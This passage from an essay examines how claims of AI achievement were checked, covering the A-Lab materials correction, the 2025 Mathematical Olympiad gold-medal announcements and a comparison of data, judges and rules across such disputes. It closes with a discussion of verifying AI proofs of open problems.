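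Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. The most common error was failing to account for disorder. Two metals in a crystal may occupy separate, regularly arranged positions (order) or share the same positions at random (disorder). The A-Lab's targets came from a database of calculated structures that were all ordered, but chemists already knew disordered versions of many of them. One target, made of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen, had almost the same predicted pattern as a known disordered compound related to the pigment Naples yellow, so a good fit to that pattern was not evidence of a new material.

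The A-Lab team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, wrote in an *Author Correction* published on 19 January 2026 that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They had also refitted the patterns by hand, and *Nature* had this work peer reviewed. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, which left 40 successes among 57 targets, and then reclassified four of the 40 as inconclusive. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), reports 36 successes and no longer has "novel" in its title.

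Both sides ended up with 36 compounds by coincidence. Leeman and colleagues' 36 excluded seven partial successes from the A-Lab's original count and included two compounds that people had helped to make. Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, overstates the error rate by reporting that the A-Lab team misidentified 12% of the compounds, which would be five of the original 41. The team removed one of those five because of the training data, so the manual refitting cast doubt on only four.

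The correction settled the question of novelty largely in the critics' favor, but the two sides still disagree about what the A-Lab made. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered, and they say each of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily only if the target is included. Leeman and colleagues think known compounds explain the patterns at least as well. The disagreement matters to chemists who want to know how reliable the software is, but it no longer affects whether the A-Lab discovered anything.

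The A-Lab team was much more open about failures than companies that announce AI proofs usually are. It reported that only 30% of the 353 recipes the laboratory tested had produced their targets. It also named the targets the laboratory failed to make and gave a likely reason for almost every failure.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for high-school students. The public could not use either model. Tomorrow's World Today reports that researchers had tried the problems on publicly available models and none scored more than 13 of 42 points, so outsiders could not have confirmed the companies' results that way.

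OpenAI gave its model the problems independently and had three former IMO medalists grade the answers. Google DeepMind took part by invitation, and the contest's official coordinators graded its model's answers. OpenAI's model solved five problems for 35 points, exactly the score needed for gold that year. The choice of graders therefore mattered more than it would have for a higher score, because an official grader who took off one point for a gap in an argument would have reduced the result to silver.

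OpenAI published the model's proofs, so any mathematician could check that they were correct. But readers could not know whether the coordinators would have awarded every point.

Much of the public argument was about when OpenAI made its announcement. The AI company Harmonic said the IMO Board had asked it and the other participating companies to wait until 28 July, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described a request to wait until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had received their acclaim. Willison quotes both Hassabis and a reply from OpenAI's Noam Brown, who said a board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that OpenAI had done so. An IMO coordinator disputed this. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a forum discussion,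 passes on a coordinator's remark that the jury and coordinators generally found OpenAI's behavior "rude and inappropriate".

Both companies may have accurately described what the organizers asked of them. OpenAI had no formal arrangement with the contest, so it may never have received the request sent to participants. The timing does not affect whether the model solved the problems.

The test conditions matter more to a judge, and neither company's grading covered them. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a post in which Alexander Wei of OpenAI said the model worked under "the same rules as human contestants", in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet. But those rules were written for people, and they don't address how many copies of a model may work at once or whether a company may choose the best of their answers. A company could have run 1,000 copies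 for the full nine hours, a total of 9,000 hours of work, and still kept to the time limit.

Google's official grade has the same weakness. The coordinators marked the answers they received but did not supervise the computers that produced them. Google said its instructions to the model included general hints on how to approach IMO problems. Such hints are acceptable if the claim is that the system can write correct solutions, and Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, praised the solutions as clear and precise. Anyone claiming that the system worked autonomously would need to disclose the hints, which a gold-medal score doesn't show.

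### Data, judges and rules

The table compares the standard that people applied in each dispute.

| Dispute | Who judged | Standard applied | What outsiders could examine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Nobody independent | IBM's assurance that nobody had intervened during play | The logs, but only after the match | The result stood; nobody tested the suspicion |
| Chip placement | *Nature* and its reviewers | Whether the paper needed correcting | Part of the code from 2022 and a pre-trained model from 2024 | An addendum after 39 months; still disputed |
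| A-Lab | *Nature* and its reviewers | Whether a pattern could be fitted without the target | Plots of the diffraction patterns from the start | A correction after 26 months |
| Olympiad: OpenAI | Three former medalists chosen by OpenAI | The panel's own grading | The solutions | An unofficial gold-medal score |
| Olympiad: Google DeepMind | The official coordinators | The contest's usual grading | The solutions | An official gold-medal score |

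Released data did the most to correct false impressions. The plots let Palgrave and his colleagues check the A-Lab's compounds one by one, even though the data were second-hand; otherwise he could have said only that he distrusted the lab's software. The chip dispute also progressed when Google released its pre-trained model, because critics could then test the version Google had accused them of ignoring. In both cases, outsiders learned more from a partial release than from the claimants' replies.

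Data alone did not end either dispute. A journal had to make the A-Lab correction official, which happened 22 months after Leeman and colleagues published their reanalysis. Independent judging was much faster at the Olympiad, where Google had an official grade within days. But the coordinators there already had a grading system and could read the answers in full. *Nature*'s reviewers had no agreed test for comparing chip layouts, and many of the relevant designs were private.

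Rules fixed beforehand might have prevented more of the argument than either data or judges. If the A-Lab team had defined "new" with its critics' help before starting, it would probably have described many of its targets differently. Kasparov would not have had to ask for the logs if a rule had required IBM to deposit each one when the game ended. This is partly guesswork, since nobody tried such rules in those cases. The four disputes also don't show how much rules, data and judges each helped, because the only quick decision came from an independent judge who also had rules to apply. First Proof later combined all three safeguards.

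### How open problems differ

The A-Lab and chip-placement disputes were mainly about whether the results were true. Outsiders can settle that question almost immediately for a theorem with a Lean proof. The proof, which AI companies already publish, therefore corresponds to the diffraction patterns in the A-Lab case. Critics of an AI proof want something closer to Deep Blue's log. Logs are harder to interpret than diffraction patterns, which are measurements of the material, because a model's reasoning record may leave out where an idea came from.

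Of the four cases, Deep Blue is the closest to the Navier–Stokes run, but signs of human help were easier to look for. A chess game has a few dozen moves, and Kasparov knew which ones he found suspicious, so an expert with the log could have gone straight to them. A critic of the Navier–Stokes run has no similar way to know where in its enormous record a decisive hint would be.

Publishing a result also compromises a later rerun much less in chemistry or chip design than for a proof. Chemists who have read the A-Lab paper can still heat the same powders again, and engineers can run AlphaChip on a new chip design.

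An olympiad has a date, a fixed set of problems and a grading system, and everyone can see which problems a model missed. A company working on an open problem would have to register the problem, the permitted human help and the number of runs before it started, so that judges had comparable rules.

*Nature* published a correction to the A-Lab paper more than two years after the paper appeared, and an addendum to the chip-placement paper after more than three years. AI companies replace their models much faster than that, so a test needed for a correction could be impossible to run by then.
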